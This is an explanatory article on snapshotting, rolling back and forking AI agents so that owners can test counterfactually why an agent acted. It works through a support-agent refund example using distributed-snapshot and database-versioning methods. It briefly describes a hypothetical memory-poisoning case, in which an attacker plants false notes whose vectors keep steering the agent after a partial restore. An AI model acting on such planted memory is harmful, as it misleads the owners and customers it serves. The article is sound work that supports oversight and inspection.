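# Consistent Snapshots and Forking of AI Agents for Counterfactual Inspection

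## The parts of an AI agent's state and what it means to copy them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. Some agents edit code and run tests, while others look up orders and pay refunds. When an agent does something its owners did not expect, reading back through what happened rarely explains why. The owners can also save the agent's state from just before the act, start a copy from that state, change one thing in the copy and see whether it does the same again. This method, called counterfactual inspection, tests what the agent would have done if that one thing had been different.

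An agent's state is hard to copy largely because it is spread across several systems. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, the conversation is stored by a program somewhere else, the agent's notes are in files or a database, and the money it has moved is recorded in a payment company's accounts.

### The refund

Suppose a shop has a support agent, and a customer asks it for a refund. The agent keeps notes between steps or sessions in a memory store, which is a database or set of files. Its context is the text and other input that the model receives at a given step, including instructions, past actions and tool results. The memory store is outside the context, so a note affects the model only after something loads it into the context.

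| Time | What happens | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads a memory note, "valued customer, waive the refund limit" | The context |
| 10:00:03 | The agent decides on a refund | The context |
| 10:00:04 | The agent has the payment service pay the customer 400 dollars | The payment service's records |
| 10:00:05 | The agent updates the order database | The order database |
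| 10:00:06 | The agent writes the note "refund done" | The memory store |

Afterwards an inspector, perhaps an engineer at the shop or an outside auditor, asks whether the waiver note caused the refund. The order of events suggests it did, but the customer's complaint alone may have been enough, the shop's standing instructions may already allow refunds of that size, or the agent may pay in one run and refuse in the next by chance.

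### How an agent runs

The program around the model is the harness. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps the conversation. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the steps are much the same elsewhere:

1. The harness assembles the context: instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's message.
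2. It sends the context to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command".
3. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends the call and its result to the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message and no tool call.

Codex resends the entire conversation at every step, so the model needs no memory of its own between calls. In the shop, the harness starts with the shop's instructions and the customer's message. The model returns a call to read the memory note, and the harness appends the note to the context. At 10:00:03 the model, now with the waiver note in its input, returns a call for a 400-dollar payment.

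Seen from outside, an agent's decision is output that the model computes from its context at that moment. Only the context, the model and its settings, and chance influence it directly. Files, databases and services matter because tool results come from them and shape every later context.

### Who holds each part

The table assumes an inspector with the same access as the agent's owner.

| Part | Who holds it | Can the inspector read it? | Can the inspector copy it? |
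|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and sampling settings | The provider holds a hosted model; the owner holds the settings | Settings yes, the model's insides no | Settings yes; a copy of the agent calls the same hosted model |
| Context | The harness, though the provider arranges the final prompt | Mostly; some parts are encrypted | Yes, as far as the harness has it |
| Memory stores | The owner or a hosting platform | Yes | Yes |
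| Tool configuration and permissions | The owner; remote tool servers hold their own tool lists | Yes | Yes, but a remote server's tools can change later |
| Sandbox files and processes | The owner or a hosting company | Yes | Yes, given tools that save running processes as well as files |
| Remote services | Whoever runs the service | Only what the interface shows | Usually not |

The inspector gets a hosted model's name and some of its settings. Sampling settings govern how the model picks the next word; temperature, for instance, sets how much chance enters the choice. *Define your agent*, from Claude developer Anthropic, describes how the company's hosted agent service, Managed Agents, stores each agent's configuration as a numbered version containing the model's ID, an effort level, the standing instructions and the tools. The inspector can list every earlier version. Overriding the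 model for a single session also replaces the effort level unless the user sets it again, so a test meant to change only the model would change both.

An inspector can copy an agent's context without being able to read or edit all of it. The harness sends the context, but Bolin explains that OpenAI's server decides how to order the pieces and controls the content of the system message, the item with the highest priority. The model's reasoning from earlier steps comes back as a short readable summary plus an encrypted block. The harness can attach that block to the next request, and the provider decrypts it on its own servers. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one. If the shop's agent ran on such a model, deleting the waiver note from a context saved after 10:00:03 could leave behind encrypted reasoning about the note.

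Memory stores are more open. In Managed Agents, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a store is a collection of text documents that the agent reads and writes as ordinary files. Its owner can read and edit them directly, and every change creates an immutable version. The platform keeps versions for 30 days and may then delete all but the recent ones. Several sessions can share one store, so a note may have come from a different session.

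The store's current contents are not enough to determine what the agent read at 10:00:00. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trace in *Memorix* how stored material reaches the context. The harness loads some rule files in full at the start, the agent opens other files as it works, and some systems search a store for passages similar to the task. Many of these systems copy the chosen text into the prompt without recording the choice, and the file at the same path may have changed since. When the agent reads a memory through a file tool, as in Managed Agents, the event record includes the read and its result.

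The tool configuration specifies which actions the agent can take and which need a person's approval. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for calling services, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. The harness's own code also belongs to this part of the state. Zhang and colleagues gave agents nine tasks that each depended on one written rule, and ran each setup four times. Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, ignores a rule file named AGENTS.md. When the researchers put the rules in a file with that name instead of CLAUDE.md, the agent went from following the rule in all four runs to following it in none on three of the tasks. Four runs per task is a small sample, but a change from twelve successes to twelve failures is unlikely to be chance. They also changed the harness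 while keeping the model and rules the same. On one task, the agent followed the rule in all four runs under two harnesses but in only one of four under a third.

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment that holds the agent's local files and running processes. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers can run the sandbox on their own machines or with a hosting company such as Cloudflare or Modal. Whoever runs it can copy it. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) says that a copy of an agent that works on a real computer must include at least its files and memory, because the usual way of saving a container (a common kind of sandbox) keeps the files but loses the running programs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping login credentials outside the sandbox so that code written by the model can never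 reach them, which means a copy of the sandbox cannot by itself spend the shop's money.

The remaining state is in remote services, systems outside the sandbox that the agent can reach only through their interfaces. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local from remote state by ownership, with local state belonging to the agent's side and remote state to the service's provider. The shop's inspector can ask the payment service whether it paid 400 dollars but cannot copy the service. The order database is also outside the sandbox, but the shop owns it, so the inspector can probably copy it. An open network connection is also hard to copy because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the machine at the other end keeps its own count of the data exchanged, and a restored copy no longer matches that count.

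### Snapshot, rollback and fork

A snapshot is a saved state of some or all of an agent's parts from which it can run again. The snapshot boundary separates the parts that are saved from those that are left out, and snapshots often leave out more than a user would guess. Strands Agents' *Snapshots*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, lists the fields that its standard snapshot saves: the messages, a set of stored values, and some internal bookkeeping. By default, the Python version does not save the standing instructions. When a snapshot is restored, any field missing from it keeps its current value. If a shop rewrote its agent's instructions on Tuesday, a conversation restored from Monday's snapshot would continue under Tuesday's instructions. One of the saved fields holds reference numbers for responses at the model provider, so the snapshot copies those numbers but not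 the responses themselves.

The copied parts must also come from the same moment, which is difficult when separate systems hold them. Suppose the order database is saved at 10:00:04 and the memory store at 10:00:06. If the agent issues a refund and notes it in memory between the two saves, the copy will have a note that the refund is done but an order that shows no refund.

Rollback returns the running agent to an earlier snapshot. It is used mainly for recovery, which has different needs from inspection. Planarian, Guo and colleagues' system, restores the files and processes and undoes remote changes where it can, but it deliberately leaves the context unchanged so that the agent can learn from the failed attempt. This is sensible for a coding agent that has just broken its own build, but it ruins the inspector's test, because an agent whose context already contains a completed refund is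 not in the position it was in at 10:00:00. In Strands Agents, loading a snapshot also restores the conversation. In both systems, restoring the agent's local state does not by itself reverse the 400-dollar refund. That requires a compensating action, a later operation that undoes the effect of an earlier one on a remote service, such as charging the customer again.

A fork starts a separate copy from a snapshot and leaves the original untouched. Inspectors prefer forks to rollbacks because forks preserve the evidence and let them start as many copies as their resources allow. Guo and colleagues keep each branch's files and processes separate, but a remote service can be separated this way only if it supports branching itself, as some databases do. If it does not, Planarian cuts the forked sandbox off from the service so that two branches do not write to the same records.

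### Logs, and record and replay

A log records what happened. In Managed Agents the log is called the session, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, enough to reconstruct a whole run. This reconstruction recovers the sequence of events but not the contents of a sandbox that has since shut down; the engineers who designed the service describe starting a fresh sandbox from a standard recipe. The log also differs from the context, because the harness may rearrange, trim or summarise events before passing them to the model. An inspector who has only the log therefore knows what the agent did but may not know exactly what the model saw.

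Record and replay goes a step further by feeding the recorded answers back to the agent. When the replayed agent asks for a payment, the replay system returns the confirmation from 10:00:04 and no money moves. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives a test for a replay of this general kind. The same starting snapshot and the same accepted events should produce the same final state, which the tester checks by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data. The model does not have to generate its words again. Replay is a good way to return to a past moment, but it stops working as soon as the copy does something new. If the copied agent asks for 150 dollars, or asks the customer for a receipt, there is no recorded answer to give it.

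Some researchers also use "replay" to mean actually running the recorded commands again. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agent failures, returns to an earlier state by re-executing every recorded action and checking that each result matches the original byte for byte before it changes anything. This works because its test environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always give the same results. Xu and colleagues count re-execution as one of three ways to return to an earlier state, along with loading a snapshot and undoing each action in turn. They reject undoing as a general method because an agent cannot reverse many of its operations, such as deleting a file. Re-execution takes more work the longer the run is, and in the shop it would also pay the customer another 400 dollars.

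### The question a fork is meant to answer

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot show whether the agent would have acted differently if one thing had been different, because a reader cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. As one example, they cite a list of 14 kinds of failure that Cemri and colleagues drew from 150 recorded runs. The list includes failures to check the work, which were also frequent in runs that succeeded.

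Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for an experiment on a frozen agent. They separate the state of the environment (files, databases), the state of the running processes (such as the position of a random-number generator) and the history that the agent can see. The experimenter holds the environment and the processes fixed, changes only the part of the history that the explanation being tested identifies, and lets the same agent continue. *ReplayRCA* changes an action instead. It replaces one step of the run and compares the outcome with that of a control fork, a second copy that is restored and continued in the same way but repeats the agent's original action. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* cautions that a fork does not by itself prove a cause, and that researchers still have to report their controls, their repeats and anything else that might explain the difference.

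To test whether the waiver note caused the refund, the inspector wants a snapshot from just before 10:00:00, when the note is still only in the memory store. The inspector starts two forks from that snapshot, one without the note and a control that keeps it, and gives both a stand-in for the payment service. If the control issues the 400-dollar refund and the other fork refuses, the note probably made the difference, but a model's output varies from run to run, so a single pair of forks is weak evidence. A snapshot from 10:00:02 would also work, but by then the note is in the context too, so the inspector has to remove it from both the context and the memory store. A snapshot from 10:00:06 is too late because the refund is already in the context and the order database, and a fork started there could only react to it.

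## Consistent snapshots of systems that exchange messages

The shop's inspector wants a snapshot from just before 10:00:00, and its parts have to come from several machines. No group of machines can save all the parts at exactly 9:59:59, but computer scientists worked out an alternative decades ago.

### Machines without a shared clock

Each machine has its own clock, and the clocks drift apart. Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* puts the error of a typical crystal clock at up to one part in a million, or a little under a tenth of a second a day. A write from the harness may reach the memory store within a few milliseconds, so if the two clocks differ by more than that, the timestamps can show the write arriving before it was sent. Resynchronising the clocks reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

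Polling the machines one after another is no better, because the agent keeps working while the requests travel. Most of what follows is based on *Distributed Snapshots*, a 1985 paper by Chandy and Lamport. They compare taking a snapshot to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too wide for one camera, several photographers cannot all take their pictures at exactly the same moment, and the birds keep moving.

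The parts of a snapshot need not be copied at the same instant. The memory store in the refund example does not change between 10:00:00 and 10:00:06, so a copy from 10:00:01 is identical to a copy from 10:00:05, and either one is consistent with a context saved at 10:00:02. Blanton's lecture slides *Global States* (2026) require only that a saved state be "logically instantaneous", meaning that it must look as if every part had stopped at once. Whether it does depends on which messages passed between the parts.

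### Happened-before

Lamport's 1978 paper replaces clock time with an order that needs no clocks. He treats a system as a collection of processes, each doing one thing after another, that communicate by sending messages. A process in this sense is anything with its own state and its own sequence of events, so the harness, the memory store and the order database each count as one. An event a happened before an event b, written a → b, in these cases:

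1. Both belong to the same process and a comes first.
2. a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain connects them: a → c and c → b.

Two events a and b are concurrent if neither a → b nor b → a holds. Lamport also interprets a → b to mean that a could have affected b. Since a may not have actually affected b, the inspector still needs forks to find a cause. Concurrent events cannot have influenced each other, regardless of their timestamps.

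In the shop, a chain of messages runs from the payment request through the payment and its confirmation to the note "refund done". Suppose a staff member edits another customer's order at 10:00:02. No message from the order database reaches the agent before it decides at 10:00:03, so the edit and the decision are concurrent.

The order can miss causal links carried by messages outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a second request on another computer. The system may rank the second request first because the phone call never passed through it. The waiver note could have a similar history. Perhaps the agent was slow to help the day before, the customer called a manager to complain, and the manager typed the note. In the shop's records, the agent's slowness and the note would look concurrent, and an inspector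 would wrongly conclude that the agent had no part in causing the note. Lamport suggests having people pass a timestamp along with such outside messages, or keeping the physical clocks close enough together that the mistake cannot occur.

### Consistent cuts and messages in transit

A cut picks one point in the history of each process and includes everything up to that point. *Global State*, a set of KTH lecture slides, defines a cut as consistent if, for every event in it, the cut also includes everything that happened before that event. Chandy's *Distributed Algorithms* gives an easier test, which requires that, on every channel, at least as many messages were sent as received before the cut.

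Suppose an inspector saves the agent's context at 10:00:02 and the memory store at 10:00:07. The saved store contains "refund done", but the context was saved four seconds before the agent sent that message. The snapshot therefore records one more message received than sent on the channel from harness to store, so the cut is inconsistent. The slides from KTH describe such a cut as an effect without a cause.

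The mismatch would spoil the experiment. The restored agent has not yet decided on a refund, but if it rereads its memory, it will find that the refund is done and will probably tell the customer that the money is on its way. An inspector who had removed the waiver note from this fork would see no payment and might conclude that the removal was the cause. A control fork that also reread its notes would not pay either, which should at least make the inspector suspicious.

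The second, subtler error is to lose a message in transit. Suppose the harness sends the write at 10:00:06 and the store receives it a twentieth of a second later. The inspector saves the context just after the write leaves and the store just before it arrives. The sender's count is now ahead of the receiver's, which is allowed, and no effect lacks its cause, but the note is lost. The copied agent has already sent it, the copied store never received it, and nothing will deliver it after a restore. An agent that opens the store in its next session finds no sign of a refund and may pay again.

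The inspector did not save the state of the channel, which Chandy and Lamport define as the sequence of messages sent along the channel, minus those received. Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008), in *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms*, use this idea to give a complete test of a saved state. If the sender's saved state includes sending a message, that message must be either in the saved channel state or recorded as received, but not both. If the sender's saved state does not include sending it, the message must be in neither place. The copy with the early context breaks the second rule, and the copy with the lost write breaks the first. The inspector can repair the copy with the lost write by also saving the write in transit.

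A simple agent's harness waits for each tool result before continuing, so a saved context that ends with a call and no result shows that something was in transit. It does not show whether the request was still on its way to the service, the service was working on it, or the reply was coming back. If the call was a 400-dollar payment, the customer may or may not have received the money.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) applies Chandy and Lamport's model to AI agents. It treats the main agent, a subagent (a second agent that the main one starts to do part of the job), the conversation state and the file system each as a process. It defines a saved state as causally consistent if, for every recorded event, the state also records every cause that belongs to a process the snapshot covers. The model leaves out messages in transit and counts any pending work that a framework saves as part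 of some process's state. This suits the coarse points at which agent frameworks save, but the standard is weaker than Kshemkalyani and Singhal's. The copy with the lost write would meet it. So would a context that contains "payment confirmed" without a copy of the payment service, because the service lies outside the snapshot boundary.

### The marker algorithm

Chandy and Lamport wanted processes to save their own states while they keep running, and still produce a consistent cut with the correct channel contents. They assume a finite set of processes connected by one-way channels, so two-way communication needs two channels. Channels don't lose or corrupt messages, and they deliver them in the order sent after a finite but possibly long delay. The processes share no clock or memory, and none stops permanently during the recording.

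Chandy and Lamport's motivating example is two processes passing a single token back and forth. If the sender's state is recorded while it holds the token, and the channel's state is recorded while the token is in transit, the record contains two tokens. If the channel is recorded first, while it is empty, and the sender is recorded after it has sent the token, the record contains none. Let n be the number of messages sent on a channel before the sender's state is recorded, and n′ the number sent before the channel's state is recorded. The record has too many messages when n < n′ and too few when n > n′, so consistency requires n = n′. Similarly, let m be the number of messages received before the receiver's state is recorded. It must equal the number received before the channel's state is recorded. The receiver cannot receive more messages than were sent, so n ≥ m, and the correct channel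 state consists of messages m + 1 to n.

The receiver can easily record those messages if it can tell which one was the nth. So the sender follows its nth message with a marker, a special message that has no effect on the system's ordinary work. The procedure runs like this:

1. Any process may start. It saves its own state and then sends a marker on each outgoing channel, ahead of any further messages.
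2. A process that receives a marker before it has saved its state saves it then, before taking any more messages from that channel. It records that channel as empty and sends markers on its own outgoing channels.
3. When a marker reaches a process that has already saved its state, the process records the channel as the messages that arrived on it between the save and the marker.
4. The recording is complete once every process has received a marker on every incoming channel. Someone then collects the pieces.

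If a path of channels leads from the starting process to every other one, all of them save their states in finite time.

In the shop's lost write, this procedure starts when the memory store saves itself without the note "refund done" and sends a marker to the harness. Before that marker arrives, the harness sends the note. When the harness receives the marker, it saves its context, which shows the note as sent, records the channel from the store as empty, and sends a marker back. The channel keeps messages in order, so the store receives the note before the marker and records it as in transit from the harness. A restore can then deliver it.

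The copy with the early context cannot occur. If the harness saves its context at 10:00:02, it sends its marker to the store before sending anything else. It sends the write four seconds later on the same channel, which delivers messages in order, so the store saves its state before the note arrives.

### A recorded state that never occurred

Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have gone from its state at the start of the recording to the recorded state, and from there to its state at the end. However, the system may never have been in the recorded state.

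Suppose the shop also runs a background program that checks customers' histories, and that for the moment even the payment service handles markers. The harness saves its context at 10:00:03 and sends out markers, but the one for the background program is slow. At 10:00:04 the harness requests the payment. At 10:00:05 the background program sends the harness a fraud warning, and then the marker reaches the program. The program saves its state with the warning already sent, and the harness records the warning as in transit. The finished snapshot shows the warning in transit and no payment requested, a state the system was never in, because the harness requested the payment a second before the program sent the warning.

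The proof shows why this is still a possible state. An event is early if it happened before its process saved its state, and late if it happened after. The payment request was late and the sending of the warning was early. Whenever a late event comes immediately before an early one, they belong to different processes. The early event can't be the receipt of a message sent in the late one, because a marker would have arrived first and made the receiver save its state before the message came. The two events can therefore be swapped without changing either of them or the state that follows. Repeating such swaps puts every early event before every late one. The reordered history is also possible, with the same events and the same initial and final states, and the recorded state occurs in it right after the last early event.

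This is good enough for recovery after a crash, since the system can carry on from any state it could have been in. It is also good enough for questions about stable properties, which stay true once they become true. An example is "This customer has received at least one refund." If it is true in the recorded state, it is true when the recording ends, and if it is false in the recorded state, it was false when the recording began. "The waiver note is in the memory store" is not stable, because anyone with access can delete the note.

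A snapshot of a state that never occurred can mislead an inspector who wants to know why the agent paid at 10:00:04. A fork started from that snapshot may receive the fraud warning before it requests a payment, and it may then refuse to pay. The refusal would show how the agent treats fraud warnings, but it would not explain the real decision, which the agent made without a warning.

Each process's saved state did occur, and the harness held that context at 10:00:03. A fork therefore starts from the true position as long as nothing new enters the context before the agent decides. The inspector can limit the damage by holding back messages in transit until the point at which the harness's log records their arrival. That log records events on a single machine, so clock drift does not affect their order.

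No such log gives the order of concurrent events on different machines. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) deals with a version of this problem for programs that share memory, where an observer can trace the flow of information, and so build up happened-before, but wants to know whether one operation really finished before another began. Taking more snapshots does not settle the order. *Complete CALM* (2026) notes that a run can have two consistent snapshots, neither of which contains the other. One might include the fraud warning without the payment request, and the other the request without the warning, so the inspector could not say which snapshot came first. An atomic snapshot rules this out by requiring one order of events that explains every answer. In the shared-memory versions discussed there, a single participant, the memory, settles that order.

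### Markers among agents

The shop owns its harness, memory store and order database, so its engineers could modify all three to handle markers, but the payment company has no reason to do the same for its service. Without a marker from the payment service, the harness never finishes recording that channel, and the snapshot omits the service's records. The snapshot has only the harness's side of the exchange, which is the calls it sent and the replies it received. Guo and colleagues' Planarian records roughly this. Its proxy for remote tools saves its position in the sequence of calls when the snapshot is taken, which is the sender's count n with nothing from the receiver to compare it to.

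*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) models a team of agents with one ordered, one-way channel from each participant to every other, which makes 20 channels for five participants and 90 for ten. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm needs ordered channels like these, but a real harness may not provide them. When it runs several tool calls at once, the results can come back in any order. Ordering is the easiest assumption to drop, since Mattern devised snapshot algorithms that need neither ordered channels nor acknowledgements. Chandy and Lamport's 1985 model also has a fixed set of processes, so an agent that starts a subagent during a recording is a harder case. The parent would have to send its marker to the new subagent before any instructions.

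When an agent calls an outside tool asynchronously, the channel's contents are on somebody else's machine. *FAME* (2026) describes a system that runs agents as short-lived cloud functions. When the agent calls a slow outside service, the service immediately returns a task number. FAME saves the agent's state, including the pending call's arguments and the step at which to continue, and shuts the agent down. When the service later calls back, FAME uses the task number to find the latest saved state and resume. The saved state contains the task number but not the answer, which does not exist yet. A fork made from that state would have the same task number, but the service would call back to the original, so the inspector would have to pass the result to the fork manually.

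Some programs write to an agent's memory in the background, such as one that condenses old conversations into notes. If the harness writes to the same store, a snapshot has to cover the channels from both. A consistent cut guarantees only that if the snapshot includes a note, it also includes the event of writing it. Two notes may still contradict each other, and *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) reports that nobody has formally defined consistency for memory that several agents share. If the store keeps old versions, as many databases do, the inspector can at least go back to an earlier one.

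The owners can also save the parts without coordination and check afterwards whether they fit together. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses vector clocks to monitor groups of agents. Each participant keeps a row of counters, one for every participant, raises its own counter at each event, and attaches the row to every message it sends. The receiver merges the incoming row into its own by keeping the larger number in each place. Suppose the harness had counted 6 events when it was saved at 10:00:02, and sending "refund done" was its 16th. The memory store saved at 10:00:07 would have 16 in the harness's place, and comparing that with the saved harness's 6 shows that the cut is bad, without any markers. The method works only if every message carries the row, which the shop can arrange for its own programs but not for the payment service.

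### Pausing between tool calls

In an agent loop, a simpler option is to take the snapshot while the harness waits for the model to choose the next action. There may be no tool call under way then, and if so, stopping everything leaves no tool messages in transit to record. Guo and colleagues use this approach in Planarian. Every tool call takes a shared lock, which many calls can hold at once. A snapshot needs an exclusive lock, so it waits for the running calls to finish and holds back new ones. Planarian then freezes the sandbox's processes, copies them and the files, records its position in the sequence of remote calls, and resumes execution. Much of the delay overlaps with the time the model takes to answer. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes the same idea within a single sandbox, capturing files and memory together between commands.

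For an inspector, the main advantage of pausing is that the paused state did occur. But Planarian cannot pause a remote service, so Guo and colleagues rely on assumptions about what the service does in the meantime. They assume that one tool call typically changes only one service, and that no other customer affects the data the agent can read or change. The method also requires every call to pass through the runtime and to be finished when it returns.

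The shop breaks several of these. Staff edit the order database while the agent is running. A background program with its own connection to the memory store keeps writing during the pause unless it also takes the lock. A payment service may return "accepted" well before the money moves. A slow call of the kind that FAME handles returns a task number at once, so the runtime would wait only for that number and miss the work still in progress.

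Pausing can also change what the system does, which Chandy and Lamport's method was designed to avoid. Guo and colleagues tested an agent on video games, where a snapshot can shift the timing of frames. To measure that effect, they ran a version that took a snapshot after every step but never rolled back. It scored higher than the version without snapshots, though chance may account for some of the gap. A short delay would hardly affect a support agent waiting for a customer to type, but it might affect an agent that has to act in real time.

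This is a good time to take the snapshot the shop's inspector wants, because the agent has made no tool calls yet and the payment service has no record of this refund that the copy could miss.

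## Memory stores and databases that keep separate versions

The shop's inspector will probably arrive a day late, when nobody can pause the agent at 9:59:59 any more. The snapshot then has to be built from whatever history each store kept while it was working. A single database can usually return to a past moment reliably, but an agent's state is spread across several stores, each with its own history.

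### How one database shows a past state

A database groups reads and writes into transactions, each of which either takes effect as a whole when it commits or has no effect. In a database with multi-version storage, an update adds a new version of a row and keeps the old one for a while. If an agent marks an order as refunded at 10:00:05, a query for the state at 10:00:02 returns the version without the refund.

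SQLite, a small database engine that keeps a whole database in an ordinary file, has one of the simplest mechanisms. In its write-ahead mode, writers append their changes to a separate log file and leave the main file alone. According to SQLite's documentation, each reader first notes the position of the last commit in the log, its "end mark". For every page it needs, the reader uses the latest copy in the log before the end mark, or the copy in the main file if there is none. Writers can keep appending because the reader ignores everything after its end mark.

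The 1995 paper *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* defined a guarantee called snapshot isolation. Each transaction gets a start timestamp and reads only what other transactions had committed by then, plus its own writes. When it is ready to commit, it gets a commit timestamp later than all existing timestamps. It may commit only if no other transaction that committed between those two timestamps wrote any of the same data. This rule, called first-committer-wins, stops one update from silently overwriting another.

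The rule compares only what transactions write, so it allows an anomaly called write skew. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives an example in which Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call. Two transactions each check that at least two doctors are on call, then one takes Alice off call and the other takes Bob off. If the transactions run one after the other, the second finds only one doctor on call and stops. If they run at the same time, both read the same starting state and change different rows, so both commit and nobody is on call.

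The shop could have the same trouble with refunds. Suppose it limits each customer to 500 dollars in total refunds, and two sessions of the agent handle two orders from one customer at the same time. Each session finds no earlier refunds and records 300 dollars against its own order, so the customer receives 600. A copy of the database made afterwards would be accurate, but the data in it would break the rule. If an inspector forked either session from that copy, the agent would find 600 dollars already refunded and decline. The original agent found no earlier refunds, so each fork needs the state that its own session read.

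Amazon's engineers accept write skew in Aurora DSQL, a database that spreads its data over many machines. Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues (2026) report in *Aurora DSQL* that few customers of Amazon's older Aurora databases choose the strictest isolation setting for production, and that developers can avoid write skew by designing their tables so that conflicting transactions write to the same row. The strictest setting would not protect a typical agent, because an agent that reads in one tool call and writes in a later one usually runs a separate transaction for each, and the customer's total can change while the model is choosing its next action.

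DSQL keeps old versions only for running transactions. Its storage servers may drop any version of a row that is more than five minutes old, except the newest, and Amazon limits how long transactions can run so that none needs an older version. An inspector looking the next morning would find only the latest state.

### Rebuilding a past state from a log

For older states, the inspector needs a log. PostgreSQL logs every change before anything else depends on that change, mainly so that it can recover from crashes. *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how to use the same log to restore an earlier state. The administrator copies the database's files periodically and archives the log continuously. To get back to 9:59:59, the administrator restores the last copy from before that time on another machine and replays the log up to that time. The copy can be internally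 inconsistent because the replay corrects it. The archived log must have no gaps from the start of the copy onwards.

The method restores a whole database server, so the shop cannot bring back only one customer's rows. The server archives each segment of the log, normally 16 megabytes, only once it is full, so on a quiet day a recent refund may not be in the archive yet unless the administrator has set a time limit. The log also leaves out the server's configuration files, which people edit by hand, so an inspector could end up running Monday's data under Wednesday's configuration.

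### Crash-consistent and application-consistent copies

Many backup tools copy the whole disk at one instant without involving the database. Engineers call such a copy crash-consistent because it holds what the disk would have held if the power had failed at that instant. According to PostgreSQL's *File System Level Backup*, a server that starts on such a copy behaves as if it had crashed and replays its log. Suppose that at 10:00:05 the order database has committed the refund and written it to the log, but the data file still shows an unrefunded order. A copy of the disk from that moment contains both, and the replay applies the refund to the data file. If the data and the log are on different disks, the administrator must take both snapshots at exactly the same time or shut the server down while taking them.

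Replaying a database's log cannot recover data that was never written to disk. Microsoft's Azure Backup documentation notes that a crash-consistent copy misses data still in memory or in a cache. If the harness holds the note "refund done" in memory for a second before writing it, a copy taken during that second will contain the refunded order but not the note, and replaying the log will not restore it.

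An application-consistent copy avoids this by having programs write out their data first. On Windows, according to Computer Weekly, the VSS service has applications deal with their pending writes and flush their memory to disk before the snapshot, then resume normal service. The pause is longer than for a crash-consistent copy, so Microsoft suggests crash-consistent copies for performance-sensitive work that can tolerate the recovery. VSS also works only for applications that come with a component for it. An in-house harness probably has none, so its engineers would have to write the flush themselves.

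### Five stores with five version numbers

Suppose the shop keeps its agent's conversations in one database and its memory notes in another. A vector index lets the agent search the notes by meaning. The agent's files are in Git, a version-control system, and a registry lists its tools and their limits. At 9:59:59 the stores might stand like this:

| Store | Its own marker for that moment |
|---|---|
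| Conversation table | Log position 48,210,336 |
| Memory notes | Transaction 9,117 |
| Vector index | Covers the notes up to transaction 9,114 |
| File store | Git commit a41f |
| Tool registry | Version 14 |

Each store can be restored correctly using its own marker, but the inspector cannot tell from the number 14 whether it goes with transaction 9,117. *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes this as usual for agents in production, where each part has some backup of its own but no shared record shows how the parts related at a given time.

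The vector index is the store most likely to be out of sync, because it is derived from other data. An embedding model turns each note into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that notes with similar meanings get similar vectors. Often a separate job does this after the note has changed. Suppose a manager deletes the waiver note at 9:59:30, in transaction 9,116, and the indexing job does not process the deletion until 10:00:30. At 10:00:00 the agent searches its memory for anything about this customer, and the deleted note's vector ranks first. If the index stores the text next to the vector, the harness loads the deleted note and the agent pays. If the index stores only the note's row number, the lookup fails, and the agent gets nothing or a less relevant note.

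The next day the inspector restores the notes to transaction 9,117, finds no waiver, and rebuilds the index from the notes because that is easy. Every fork, including the control, now lacks the waiver and pays no refund, so the original refund looks like a fluke. It happened because at 10:00:00 the index still held the waiver that had been deleted from the notes. A consistent cut can include a deletion that has left one store but not yet reached the other, so the inspector should restore the index as it was at 10:00:00.

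tianpan.co works through the opposite mistake. An attacker plants false memories on Tuesday, and on Thursday the owners restore the memory store from Monday's backup without touching the index. The planted text is gone from memory, but its vectors still win searches. The scenario is hypothetical, though nothing in it is far-fetched. The post adds that if the owners have changed embedding models in the meantime, old and new vectors are not comparable, and a search over a mixture returns wrong neighbours without any error.

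An index need not lag behind the data it covers if both are in the same database. DSQL commits changes to a row and its indexes atomically, with the same timestamp. A vector index would have the same guarantee if it were stored in the same database as the notes and the database updated both in one transaction.

The tool registry causes a different kind of error. In response to the refund, the shop lowers the payment tool's limit from 500 dollars to 200 the next morning, and the registry moves to version 15. The inspector restores the conversation, the notes and the index correctly but lets the forks use the live registry. The fork without the waiver note does not pay 400 dollars, and the inspector may blame the missing note. A control fork would also fail to pay, which would reveal the mistake. If the restored context still contains the old tool description, the agent will try to pay 400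 dollars and receive an error that the original agent did not, and everything it does next will be a response to that error. A renamed tool, another of tianpan.co's examples, is easier to notice because the call fails outright.

### The microservices backup theorem

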